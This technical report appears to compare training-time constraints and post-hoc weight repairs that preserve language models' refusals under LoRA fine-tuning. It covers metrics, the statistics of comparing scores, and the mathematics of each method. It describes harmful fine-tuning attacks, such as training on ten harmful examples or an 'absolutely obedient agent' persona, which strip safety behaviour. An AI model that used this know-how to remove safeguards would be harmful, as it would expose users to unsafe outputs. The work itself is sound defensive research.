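# Keeping language models safe through fine-tuning: training-time constraints compared with post-hoc repair

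## How fine-tuning weakens refusals and how the loss is measured

A large language model begins as a *base model*, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model has no particular tendency to refuse requests. The developer then trains it further, on demonstrations and human preferences, until it follows instructions and declines harmful requests. The result is an *aligned model*. Alignment in this sense is a matter of degree. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models in their released, aligned form on 1,840 unsafe prompts, and a safety classifier flagged between 5% and 27% of the answers, depending on the model.

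*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples of the task the model will do, such as school mathematics or database queries. Several vendors sell it as a service, in which the customer uploads the examples and the vendor trains and hosts the resulting model. Fine-tuning makes the wanted answers more probable by changing the weights θ by an amount Δθ to minimise the sum over all examples of −log p(answer | prompt; θ + Δθ). No term in that sum concerns refusals, so they survive only if the updates happen not to affect them or if someone adds a step to protect them.

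### The update that LoRA trains

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, and most work on safe fine-tuning uses a cheaper procedure, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. Take one weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. For an input x the layer now computes

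h = Wx + BAx.

The number r is the *rank* of the update and is far smaller than d or k. Matrix A reduces the k input numbers to r numbers, and B maps those r numbers to the d outputs. With r = 8, any change the finished update makes to the layer's output is a mixture of eight patterns. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trained values as r times the sum of the layer's input and output widths. For r = 8 and a width of 4,096 on both sides, that is 65,536 values, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

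B starts at zero, so training begins with exactly the aligned model, including its refusals. After training, the developer can add BA to W and run the merged matrix with no extra computation, or subtract BA to recover the original. BA therefore contains everything that fine-tuning changed in the layer. A *training-time constraint* restricts or penalises BA during training, while a *post-hoc repair* projects, prunes or merges the finished weights.

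### How refusals fade

Several groups found in the autumn of 2023 that fine-tuning can remove an aligned model's refusals. In the best-known study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers, for five passes over the data (*epochs*). The share of harmful test prompts whose answers received the worst possible rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on OpenAI's service cost less than 20 US cents, and fine-tuning Llama took five gradient steps.

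Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data contains no harmful text. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples with no toxic content, in which the model takes on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent". After ten epochs of training on them, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed on 87.3% of the test prompts. Data not designed as an attack also weakened refusals. One epoch on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the failure rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to higher failure rates.

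Newer open models have the same weakness. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) fine-tuned five models from the Phi, Llama and Qwen families on 300 harmful examples for 20 epochs. On a harmful-prompt test, where higher is less safe, all five models scored below 9% before fine-tuning and about 97% after.

*Benign fine-tuning*, on data with no harmful examples, has a much less uniform effect. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for five epochs on different datasets. The model complied with 1.5% of harmful prompts before fine-tuning, and with 95.5% after training on harmful data, 28.5% after database code and 7.6% after school mathematics. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning can also reduce harmful answers. Training on the mathematics set GSM8K raised the share of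 harmful answers from 9.4% to 11.2% in a Llama model with one billion parameters, but lowered it from 27.0% to 8.5% in a Qwen model with four billion. The Qwen model was the least safe of the four before fine-tuning, so it had more room to improve.

Qi and colleagues suggested two possible reasons why training on mathematics might weaken refusals: *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of a network to lose old behaviour as it learns new behaviour, and a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), presents measurements on Llama2-7B that are consistent with forgetting. Raising the share of harmful examples in the data increased the model's loss on its original safety examples and moved its internal activations on those examples further from their state after alignment.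 The model also relearned harmful behaviour, since training on harmful answers made other harmful answers, absent from the fine-tuning data, more probable. Fine-tuning on a sentiment-classification set alone hardly changed how harmful the model was.

Zhang and colleagues looked at the directions of the updates instead. If g_s is the gradient of the refusal loss and g_t is the gradient of the task loss, one training step of size η moves the weights by −ηg_t and, to a first approximation, changes the refusal loss by −η(g_s · g_t). When the two gradients point in opposing directions, the dot product is negative and the refusal loss rises, even if no example in the batch is harmful. They found that the gradients often conflict, and that the safety gradients occupy only a few dimensions while the task gradients spread over many. If that holds generally, one could remove the conflicting part with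 little loss of task performance, either from each step or from the total update after training. The finding does not establish that this conflict causes most of the damage, since forgetting could produce similar curves.

### Where a defence can act

Huang and colleagues sort defences by when they are applied. Before fine-tuning, a developer can clean the pre-training text or change the alignment stage so that later updates do less harm. During fine-tuning, the provider can alter the training procedure or the data. After fine-tuning, the provider can try to restore any safety the model has lost. The survey assumes that the customer controls only the uploaded examples and the provider controls everything else, so the provider can use any of these defences. Repeating the full alignment stage after every job is usually impractical because it costs too much and may undo the customer's fine-tuning.

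This report compares training-time constraints with post-hoc repair. Training-time constraints are only some of the defences that the survey groups as applying during fine-tuning. The others include mixing safety examples into the data, changing the system prompt and filtering out harmful uploads. Constraints and repair also overlap somewhat. The survey classifies *Panacea* (2025) as a post-fine-tuning defence because it corrects the weights at the end, but it computes the correction during training.

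Huang and colleagues declined to say which type of defence works best against which type of attack, because papers test defences differently. Some use only harmful data and others only benign data, and even papers that simulate the same attack use different examples. This also makes it difficult to compare training-time constraints with post-hoc repairs, and any comparison depends heavily on what the test scores mean.

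### Test prompts

Studies repeatedly use three collections of harmful prompts. One is HEx-PHI, which Qi and colleagues built from the uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies forbid. It has 330 instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories. The categories include malware, fraud and child abuse, but also political campaigning and tailored financial advice, which a vendor may forbid by contract even if no one considers them dangerous in the way malware is. The mix matters because Qi and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning weakened refusals more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for the other categories.

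AdvBench is a set of 520 harmful behaviours written as instructions. According to *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024), its purpose was to find a single string of text that makes a model comply with as many of the instructions as possible. *Safety Arithmetic* (2024) lists cybercrime, discrimination, misinformation and threats among AdvBench's topics.

BeaverTails is much larger. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) describes versions with 30,000 and 330,000 examples and 14 categories of harm. Because it contains harmful prompts with both safe and unsafe answers, researchers use it for both harmful training data and test prompts. Huang and colleagues insist that the samples for attack, defence and testing must not overlap. Even with separate samples, a defence trained on BeaverTails is tested on material similar to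 its training data when the test prompts also come from BeaverTails. The number of test prompts also varies between papers that propose defences. *Antibody* (2026) uses 699, while *Booster* (2024) samples 1,000.

### Scores

The *harmful ratio*, p, is the share of deliberately harmful examples in the fine-tuning set. If the set has 1,000 examples and p = 0.1, 100 are harmful and 900 come from the task. In benign fine-tuning, p = 0. *Panacea* uses p = 0.1 by default.

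The *harmful score*, HS, describes the fine-tuned model. The experimenter puts N harmful prompts to it and passes each answer to a *judge model*, a classifier or a second language model that labels the answer safe or unsafe. Then

HS = 100 × (number of answers flagged unsafe) / N,

and lower is better. *Attack success rate*, ASR, is the percentage of harmful prompts with which the model complies. It sounds like the same thing and often nearly is, but papers define it differently. Zhang and colleagues count failures to abstain on HEx-PHI, with a classifier from another benchmark, HarmBench, as judge. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 to rate harm from 1 to 5 and counted only the fives, under the name "harmfulness rate". Goel and colleagues report both ASR and HS, and for Llama-3.1-8B after plain fine-tuning on harmful data the first is about 97% and the second, on HEx-PHI, about 82%. One cannot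 take an HS from one paper and subtract an ASR from another.

*Fine-tuning accuracy* (FA) is the model's accuracy on the test set of the task it was fine-tuned for. On GSM8K, this is the share of problems for which the model gives the right final number. Open-ended tasks such as summarising have no single right answer, so researchers instead measure overlap with a reference text or use a rating from GPT-4.

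Judges make mistakes, and they disagree with one another. Huang and colleagues checked the BeaverTails moderation model, a common choice for HS, and found that it classified 7.71% of harmful samples as harmless and 3.64% of harmless ones as harmful. They were considering its use for filtering training data, and the rates on test answers may differ. If the rates were the same, a model that never gave an unsafe answer would still have an HS of about 3.6. False alarms affect both methods in a comparison, so they need not favour either, but they make very low scores hard to tell apart.

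### How large a gap chance can produce

Suppose two defences are each tested on 250 prompts, and one scores an HS of 4.0 and the other 5.6. The first gave 10 unsafe answers and the second gave 14, so the 40% higher HS reflects only four more unsafe answers.

If h is the share of unsafe answers and N the number of prompts, the standard error of h is √(h(1 − h)/N). This gives 1.24 percentage points for h = 4.0% and 1.45 for h = 5.6%. If the two results are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(1.24² + 1.45²) = 1.91 points. The observed gap of 1.6 points is smaller than one standard error, and a rough 95% interval for the true gap runs from −2.1 to 5.3 points, so the second defence could easily be the better one.

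Both models normally see the same prompts, so a sharper test compares them only on the prompts where their results differ. The first defence looks best if its 10 failures are all among its rival's 14. The models then differ on four prompts, and the first defence does better on all of them. If the two defences were equally good, all four differences would favour the same one by chance one time in eight. The usual threshold for statistical significance is one in twenty, so even this result would not be significant.

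The same formula gives the smallest gap that clears a 95% threshold for test sets of other sizes, again treating the two results as independent:

| Test prompts | Gap needed when HS is near 5 | Gap needed when HS is near 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 3.8 points | 8.8 points |
| 330 (HEx-PHI) | 3.3 points | 7.6 points |
| 520 (AdvBench) | 2.6 points | 6.1 points |
| 699 (BeaverTails, in *Antibody*) | 2.3 points | 5.2 points |
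| 1,000 (BeaverTails, in *Booster*) | 1.9 points | 4.4 points |

These figures are minimums because they account only for variation in which prompts are in the test. Training again with a different random seed adds more variation. The same calculation applies to accuracy. If two methods each solve about half of 1,000 mathematics problems, their scores must differ by at least 4.4 points to be distinguishable from chance.

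### Reading safety together with accuracy

A model that learns nothing from fine-tuning keeps its refusals, so safety has to be measured alongside task performance. In experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 5.1% of the unsafe prompts and solved 45.9% of the GSM8K problems before any fine-tuning. After ordinary LoRA training, it gave harmful answers to 6.9% and solved 68.5%. The original model is better on harm alone, but it is no use to a customer who wants the higher accuracy.

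A customer who checks only accuracy on their task can miss a loss of safety. Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning accuracy (FA) barely changed as they mixed more harmful data into the training set, while the harmful score (HS) rose.

Shrinking the fine-tuning update can also make a model look safer. One way is to multiply the update BA by a number c between 0 and 1. At c = 1 the model is fully fine-tuned, and at c = 0 it is the aligned model. Intermediate values will often recover some refusals but lose some accuracy, and a lower learning rate or an earlier stop can do something similar during training. So a constraint or repair that lowers both HS and FA may only have made the update smaller. The informative comparison is between the method's HS and the HS of plain fine-tuning, weakened in one of these ways until its FA is the same.

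## What the compared methods do to the weights

Of the seven methods that recur in the published comparisons, SaLoRA, GuardSpace and AsFT constrain the update while the model trains, and Safe LoRA, SafeMERGE, CSULoRA and Antidote repair the finished weights. To identify which weight changes could weaken refusals, SaLoRA, GuardSpace and Antidote use the activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next) that harmful text produces. AsFT, Safe LoRA, SafeMERGE and CSULoRA use the alignment direction, which is the difference between the aligned model's weights and those of its base model.

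Most of the methods use the same two pieces of linear algebra. The *singular value decomposition* (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of patterns σᵢuᵢzᵢᵀ. Each pattern maps one input direction zᵢ to one output direction uᵢ, with a strength given by the *singular value* σᵢ. A *projector* is a matrix that keeps the part of a vector lying in a chosen subspace and removes the rest. If the columns of U are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, then UUᵀ keeps only the part of a vector in the subspace they span, and I − UUᵀ removes that part.

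### Protecting the response to harmful prompts

In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat to recognise harmful prompts with safe replies. After the model underwent ordinary LoRA training, the classifier's accuracy was more than 10% lower in every layer. They concluded that LoRA alters the features that refusals depend on, and designed SaLoRA to preserve those features.

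The developer runs about 300 harmful prompts with safe replies through the aligned model and records the inputs X_h to each adapted layer. An SVD of the layer's outputs, WX_h, gives the output directions that are strongest on this text. SaLoRA puts the top 32 into a matrix U and places a fixed matrix S = I − UUᵀ after the adapter. The layer then computes

h = W′x + SBAx.

Since UᵀS = 0, the adapter adds nothing along those 32 directions for any prompt, harmful or not, whatever values training gives to A and B. But in a layer with 4,096 outputs, the adapter can still move the output along any of the other 4,064 directions. SaLoRA therefore keeps only the strongest part of a layer's output on harmful prompts unchanged.

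Ideally, S would make the adapter's contribution on harmful text, SBAX_h, perpendicular to WX_h, but no one knows A and B before training. Li and colleagues instead minimise ‖SWX_h‖, because this norm times the size of the adapter's contribution is an upper bound on the overlap. Setting S to zero would minimise the norm but also disable the adapter, so they fix the number of directions that S removes.

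The fixed matrix also makes training harder. With LoRA's usual starting values, SaLoRA did worse than plain LoRA on commonsense questions. Li and colleagues therefore start A and B from the strongest patterns in W, projected onto the output directions that matter most for the new task. They subtract the starting product SB₀A₀ from the frozen weights, giving W′ = W − SB₀A₀, so the model initially behaves exactly like the aligned model.

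SaLoRA adds little time to fine-tuning. One epoch on Alpaca took 0.12 hours of preparation and 2.98 hours of training, compared with 2.95 hours for plain LoRA. After training, the developer multiplies S into B, which gives a thin matrix the same size as B. The saved file is twice as large as LoRA's because it must also contain the starting adapter.

GuardSpace works on the layer's inputs instead of its outputs. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, give the following procedure for each layer:

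1. Run harmful prompts through the aligned model, collect the layer's inputs as the columns of X, and compute C = XXᵀ. An eigenvector of C with a large eigenvalue is an input direction that these prompts use heavily. An eigenvalue of zero marks a direction that they never use.
2. Take the SVD of WC and multiply it by C⁻¹, which recovers W as a sum of patterns ordered by how much they matter on harmful prompts. Start B and A from the r patterns with the smallest singular values.
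3. Put the eigenvectors of C with eigenvalue zero into a matrix Q̂ and form the null-space projector P = Q̂Q̂ᵀ.
4. Freeze W′ = W − BAP, computed with the starting values of B and A, and then train B and A in the layer h = (W′ + BAP)x.

By default r is 128. The starting patterns come from 520 AdvBench prompts, and the projector comes from 520 prompts in a set that Zhang, Yang and colleagues call RealToxicityPrompts. However, their citation and download link both point to SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests.

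### What GuardSpace guarantees

The projector removes every direction that the probe prompts use, so PX = 0. To see why, note that PCP = 0 by construction. Since PCP = (PX)(PX)ᵀ, and a matrix times its own transpose is zero only if the matrix is zero, PX must be zero too. It follows that

(W′ + BAP)X = W′X = WX,

for any values of B and A. The first adapted layer gives the same outputs on the probe prompts as before fine-tuning, so the next layer receives the same inputs, and so on through the whole model. No amount of training can change the model's internal state on those prompts. SaLoRA has no such guarantee.

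How much that protects depends on what X contains. The published procedure feeds in harmful prompts without replies. If X holds only prompt tokens, the guarantee covers the model's prediction of the first token of its answer, which matters a lot for refusals because they often start with the same few words. But that token then becomes an input that was never in X, so the adapter can affect everything after it. SaLoRA's probe data, by contrast, include the replies.

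The "eigenvalue zero" criterion, taken literally, would also usually prevent the adapter from learning anything. C has as many rows as the layer has inputs, 4,096 in Llama-2-7B, and its rank can be as high as the number of tokens in the probe set. If the 520 prompts average 20 tokens, X has 10,400 columns, far more than 4,096, so C will generally have no zero eigenvalues and P will be the zero matrix. Since GuardSpace models do learn their tasks, the implementation presumably treats small eigenvalues as zero, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues state no cutoff. With a cutoff, the guarantee becomes approximate. The squared size of PX equals the sum of the eigenvalues treated as zero, so a higher cutoff gives the adapter more directions in which to learn but lets the outputs on harmful prompts drift further.

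The starting values have the opposite requirement, since C must have no zero eigenvalues for step 2 to invert it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues therefore add a positive amount to the diagonal of C until the inverse is accurate enough.

Protection is not guaranteed for a harmful prompt outside the probe set. Fine-tuning changes the layer's output on a new input x by (BA − B₀A₀)Px, where B₀A₀ is the starting adapter. This change is guaranteed to be zero only if x is a linear combination of inputs already in X. Zhang, Yang and colleagues expect the protection to carry over if the probe prompts cover enough kinds of malicious request. Protection did depend on coverage in their tests, where the harmful score was 24.8% with 120 probe prompts and between 4% and 6% with more than 220. Adding prompts covers more harmful inputs but leaves fewer directions for learning the task.

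### Using the difference between two checkpoints

Four of the methods need no activations, because many developers publish both the aligned model and its base model. For each layer, the alignment direction is

V = W_aligned − W_base.

The difference between the aligned and base models' weights reflects everything the model learned after base training, including ordinary instruction-following, so it is at best a proxy for safety. Whether a distinct safety subspace exists is a separate question.

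Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, treat the columns of V as spanning the safe output directions. The projector onto that span is

Π = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

After training has finished, Safe LoRA takes the update ΔW = BA in each layer and computes its cosine similarity with the projected update,

ρ = ⟨ΔW, ΠΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖ΠΔW‖).

Here ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the products, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If ρ is below a threshold τ, Safe LoRA replaces ΔW with ΠΔW. Otherwise it leaves the layer unchanged, to preserve what the model has learned. Instead of setting a threshold, the developer can project the K layers with the lowest ρ.

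The right amount of projection varies between models. Hsu and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat needed it in about 11% of layers and Llama-3-8B-Instruct in up to 35%. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the released code sets τ = 0.5 and that τ = 0.35 projected very few layers. Safe LoRA needs no training data. If no base model is available, the developer can replace it with a copy of the aligned model fine-tuned on harmful examples, which gave very similar scores.

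Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, use the same formula during training. They observed that moving the weights along the alignment direction left refusals largely intact, while small moves in a perpendicular, harmful direction quickly destroyed them. AsFT therefore penalises the part of the update that the projector would remove:

loss = task loss + λ‖(I − Π)BA‖².

The default is λ = 1. Accuracy stayed stable up to λ = 10 and fell beyond it. For models without a published base checkpoint, AsFT has a variant that uses harmful data to find harmful directions and then steers the update away from them.

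### Why the exact projector removes nothing

Suppose V is square and has full rank, meaning that none of its columns is a combination of the others. Then V has an inverse, and

Π = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ = V V⁻¹ (Vᵀ)⁻¹ Vᵀ = I.

The projector is the identity matrix and removes nothing, because V's 4,096 independent columns span all 4,096 dimensions of the output space.

This case is ordinary, since both methods attach adapters to the layers' query and value matrices, which are 4,096 by 4,096 in Llama-2-7B. If the developer aligned the model by updating all its weights, V will almost certainly have full rank, and for a square layer the formula then gives the identity. V would lack full rank only if one column were an exact linear combination of the others, in which case VᵀV would have no inverse and the formula would be undefined.

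The projector requires the inverse of VᵀV, so it can't be computed for layers with fewer outputs than inputs. Llama-3-8B's value matrices, for example, have 1,024 outputs and 4,096 inputs, so VᵀV is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of rank 1,024 at most and has no inverse. The projector removes something only in layers with more outputs than inputs.

Safe LoRA and AsFT both reduce to plain LoRA when Π = I. In Safe LoRA, ΠΔW equals ΔW, so their similarity is always 1 and no threshold below 1 triggers a projection. In AsFT, the penalty is zero for every λ.

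Hsu and colleagues don't use Π in practice. They replace it with

M = VVᵀ/‖V‖,

and their stated reason is speed: computing M took 0.0086 seconds and computing Π 2.17 seconds. They did try both on Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on 100 harmful examples. On a harmfulness scale from 1 (safest) to 5, the model scored 1.055 with M and 1.18 with Π.

The score of 1.18 is surprisingly low. An identity matrix would have left the harmful update untouched, and an unrepaired model should score far higher, given what Qi and colleagues achieved with ten examples. So the computed matrix can't have been the identity. Rounding is a likely reason. Forming VᵀV squares the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values, and inverting such a matrix at ordinary precision can produce large errors. If that happened, the repair came from numerical error, not from the geometry that motivates the method.

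### What the substitute does instead

M multiplies the part of the update along output direction uᵢ by σᵢ²/‖V‖, where σᵢ is the strength of that direction in V. It is not a true projector, which would multiply each part by either 1 or 0. M gives relatively more weight to the directions that alignment changed most, which may be sensible but has two side effects.

One effect of M is to change the size of the update. Its multipliers add up to exactly ‖V‖. Suppose alignment changed a typical weight in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix by 0.001. Then ‖V‖ is about 4.1, and the average multiplier is 4.1/4,096, or 0.001. How much M changes a given update depends on the singular values of V. If alignment spread its changes over many directions, M shrinks the update to almost nothing, and "projecting" a layer is nearly the same as deleting its adapter. If alignment concentrated almost everything in one direction,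 M multiplies the update in that direction by about 4. A control experiment would delete the adapter in the layers that Safe LoRA selects and check whether the scores differ.

M also changes the meaning of the similarity test. With a true projector, ρ is the share of the update's length that lies in the subspace. With M, an update that lies entirely along a single direction uᵢ has ρ = 1 however small its multiplier, because M only rescales it. Take two directions with multipliers 1 and 0.01:

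| Update | ρ with a projector onto the strong direction | ρ with M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entirely in the strong direction | 1 | 1 |
| Split equally between the two | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Entirely in the weak direction | 0 (nothing remains) | 1 |

The update unrelated to the main alignment direction passes the test, while the mixed one could fail it. Real updates spread over many directions, so this extreme case is unlikely, but a high ρ under M doesn't show that an update overlaps with what alignment changed.

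It is less clear what AsFT's implementation computes. Yang and colleagues give only the exact formula and mention no approximation, but they report that the harmful score falls as λ rises. That could not happen if the penalty were always zero, so their program must compute something other than the identity.

AsFT may use M, as Safe LoRA does. If most of M's multipliers are tiny, I − M is close to the identity, and the penalty is close to λ‖BA‖². That is an ordinary penalty on the size of the update, which pulls the weights back towards the aligned model in every direction.

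V may instead be one long vector of weights, as the name "alignment direction" suggests. The formula then gives a true projector onto a single direction, and the penalty becomes λ‖BA‖²(1 − c²), where c is the cosine similarity between the update and V. Yang and colleagues measured c at about 0.0006 for harmful updates and 0.008 for random ones. With either value, the penalty covers more than 99.99% of the update's squared length, so this version too is effectively a penalty on the update's size.

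In an ablation, Yang and colleagues penalised the component along the alignment direction instead, and the harmful score stayed high at every λ. They read this as evidence that the direction of the constraint matters. But if that component is nearly zero, penalising it does almost nothing, so the score would stay high whether or not direction matters. A better test would compare AsFT with a plain penalty λ‖BA‖², tuned to give the same accuracy.

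### Merging layers and shrinking updates

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, keep Safe LoRA's test but change what happens to the layers that fail it. Before the repair, the developer trains a separate safe adapter on harmful prompts with safe replies. SafeMERGE then computes ρ for each layer of the task adapter, using M. If ρ is below τ, the new update is a weighted average,

ΔW_merged = αΔW_task + (1 − α)ΔW_safe,

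and all other layers keep the task update. The best value of τ was lowest for Qwen-2, at 0.65, and highest for Llama-3.1, at 0.75, with Llama-2 in between at 0.7. Djuhera and colleagues merged 28 adapter layers in Llama-2, 29 in Llama-3.1 and 34 in the Qwen models. More elaborate ways of merging had no clear advantage over the average.

SafeMERGE uses M only to select layers, and multiplying M by any positive constant leaves ρ unchanged, so the size of M doesn't matter here. SafeMERGE therefore avoids the shrinking problem, but the meaning of the test is still unclear. Unlike Safe LoRA, it also adds new training on refusals, through the safe adapter. Training this adapter is most of the extra work. Djuhera and colleagues trained candidates on 100 to 2,500 examples and kept the one with the fewest harmful answers. The developer can reuse the adapter for every later task, and the merging doesn't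 need a GPU.

CSULoRA returns to a projector, but a well-defined one. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues take an approximate SVD of V and keep only the strongest directions, enough to account for 95% of the sum of squared singular values. Dropping the weak directions solves the full-rank problem, because the remaining ones no longer fill the space. They do this for outputs and inputs separately, which gives a projector P_L for the output side and P_R for the input side. Together these split the update into four blocks:

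- P_L ΔW P_R lies in the alignment subspace on both sides.
- P_L ΔW (I − P_R) lies in it only on the output side.
- (I − P_L) ΔW P_R lies in it only on the input side.
- (I − P_L) ΔW (I − P_R) lies outside it on both.

CSULoRA keeps the fully aligned block and multiplies each of the others by 1/(1 + λ_b). The penalty λ_b comes from the update itself. If E_b is the sum of squared entries in block b, then

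λ_b = E_b / (E_aligned + 0.05 E_total).

This is the exact solution to an optimisation problem that balances staying close to the original update against the size of the three penalised blocks. A penalised block barely shrinks if it is much smaller than the aligned block, but shrinks a lot if it dominates the update. The 0.05 limits the shrinkage, so even if the whole update lies in one penalised block, λ_b is 20 and about 5% of the update remains.

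"Soft" shrinkage can still shorten the update by more than half. Suppose the fully aligned block holds 10% of the total, the two mixed blocks 20% each and the outside block 50%. The denominator is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. The mixed blocks have λ_b = 1.33 and shrink to 43% of their length, and the outside block has λ_b = 3.33 and shrinks to 23%. The corrected update is 45% as long as the original, so a fair control would multiply the whole adapter by 0.45.

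The corrected matrix can have twice the adapter's original rank r, so CSULoRA runs another SVD and keeps only the r strongest patterns, which gives the result the same shape as the original adapter. The method needs no data and has no threshold to tune, although the 95% and the 0.05 are also chosen values. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues caution that the subspace may be noisy or incomplete, that it may also reflect things other than safety, and that the method gives no formal guarantee.

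### Pruning individual weights

Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) designed *Antidote* to repair a model regardless of the learning rate and number of epochs used in the customer's job. They assume that some weights are responsible for harmful answers and set those weights to zero, without using a subspace.

To find them, the provider runs harmful prompts with harmful answers through the fine-tuned model and gives each weight w_j the score

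|w_j| × (size of the input that w_j multiplies),

averaged over the examples. This is the Wanda score, which comes from work on compressing models. A weight of 0.02 on an input of size 50 scores 1.0, while a weight of 0.1 on an input of size 5 scores 0.5, so the smaller weight counts as more important. Compression removes the weights with the lowest scores. Antidote removes those with the highest, by default the top 20%, in a single step with no further training. For GSM8K, Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues lowered the share to 5%.

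The score measures how much a weight contributes on harmful text without comparing that to its contribution on harmless text, so a weight that matters for fluent English in general will also score highly. Pruning sets the weight to zero, whereas deleting an adapter would restore the aligned model's value. The method therefore depends on pruning a large enough share of weights to remove harmful behaviour, but a small enough share to preserve performance on the task. The provider also needs a set of harmful answers (2,000 examples by default), which none of the other methods requires in its standard form.

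### Timing, sources and extra resources

The post-hoc repairs can work on an adapter that someone else has already trained. The training-time constraints require control of the training run and may need to keep their matrices in memory throughout. For Llama-2-7B, one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix for each query and value layer takes about 2.1 GB in total at 16-bit precision. Safe LoRA, a post-hoc repair, can load its matrices from disk one layer at a time.

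| Method | When it acts | Source of the subspace | Extra resources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SaLoRA | During training | Layer outputs on harmful prompts with safe replies | About 300 prompt–reply pairs; task samples for the starting values; twice the adapter storage |
| GuardSpace | During training | Layer inputs on harmful prompts | 520 prompts for the starting values and 520 for the projector; matrix decompositions for each layer |
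| AsFT | During training | Alignment direction | Base checkpoint; a choice of λ |
| Safe LoRA | After training | Alignment direction | Base checkpoint; a choice of τ or K |
| SafeMERGE | After training | Alignment direction, used only to select layers | Base checkpoint; a safe adapter trained on 100 to 2,500 examples; choices of τ and α |
| CSULoRA | After training | Strongest input and output directions of the alignment direction | Base checkpoint; matrix decompositions for each layer |
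| Antidote | After training | None; it scores individual weights on harmful text | 2,000 harmful prompts with harmful answers; a choice of pruning share |

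## What the timing of a constraint can change by itself

Published studies usually compare a training-time constraint built on one subspace with a post-hoc repair built on another, so a difference in scores could come from the subspace, the timing or both. We can isolate the effect of timing theoretically by working out how the result changes when a developer applies the same projector after training instead of during it.

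Take GuardSpace's null-space projector P, for which PX = 0 on the probe inputs X. Training under the constraint gives some update B₁A₁P. Training freely and projecting afterwards gives another, B₂A₂P. The two adapters will differ, but

B₁A₁PX = B₂A₂PX = 0,

so both models reproduce the aligned model's outputs on the probe prompts. The same holds for a projector on the output side: at either time, the adapter ends up adding nothing along the closed directions. Timing therefore can't change how well the probe prompts are protected. It can change only the task loss and the model's behaviour on other prompts, which include most or all of the harmful prompts in a typical test.

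This argument holds only if the projector is hard and fixed in advance. AsFT's penalty discourages movement without forbidding it, so AsFT differs from a full projection in the strength of the constraint as well as its timing. Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE select layers by inspecting the finished update, so their selection step has no exact equivalent during training.

### Why training can compensate for a closed direction

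The following illustration has two weights and is not a model of any real network. The aligned model sits at w = (0, 0), and the task loss is

L(w) = ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*), with H = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and w* = (1, 1).

Suppose that refusals depend on the second weight staying at zero, so only the first may move.

| Procedure | Final weights | Task loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | (0, 0) | 3 |
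| Free training | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Free training, then projection | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Training under the constraint | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 |

Both protected models end with the second weight at zero, but the constrained one has the lower loss. Free training sets both weights to 1. The projection then resets the second weight to zero but leaves the first at 1, which is the best value only when the second weight is also 1. The constraint instead holds the second weight at zero throughout training, so the loss for a first weight of a is (a − 1)² − (a − 1) + 1, which is lowest at a = 1.5.

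The off-diagonal 1s in H make this possible because they let a change in the first weight partly compensate for the constraint on the second. Timing makes no difference if H is diagonal. With H = [[2, 0], [0, 2]], for example, both procedures end at (1, 0) with a loss of 1.

The same calculation works for any number of weights. Write f for the directions that may move and c for the closed ones. Constrained training shifts the open weights by an extra H_ff⁻¹H_fc w*_c compared with projection, and lowers the loss by

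½ w*_cᵀ H_cf H_ff⁻¹ H_fc w*_c.

The gain is large when the closed directions mattered to the task and the open directions can substitute for them. It is zero when H_fc, the block of H that couples the open and closed directions, is zero.

Projection can leave the task loss higher than it was before fine-tuning. With −1.5 in place of the off-diagonal 1s, the loss starts at 0.5. Projecting after training raises it to 1, while training under the constraint lowers it to about 0.44. Constrained training that reaches its minimum can't do worse than the starting point, because the starting point satisfies the constraint.

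The advantage comes from optimising the task after closing the direction, which a developer can also do after fine-tuning. In the illustration, projecting to (1, 0) and then training the first weight a little longer also reaches (1.5, 0), so post-hoc repair is at a disadvantage here only if the developer stops after the projection.

### Compensation and harmfulness

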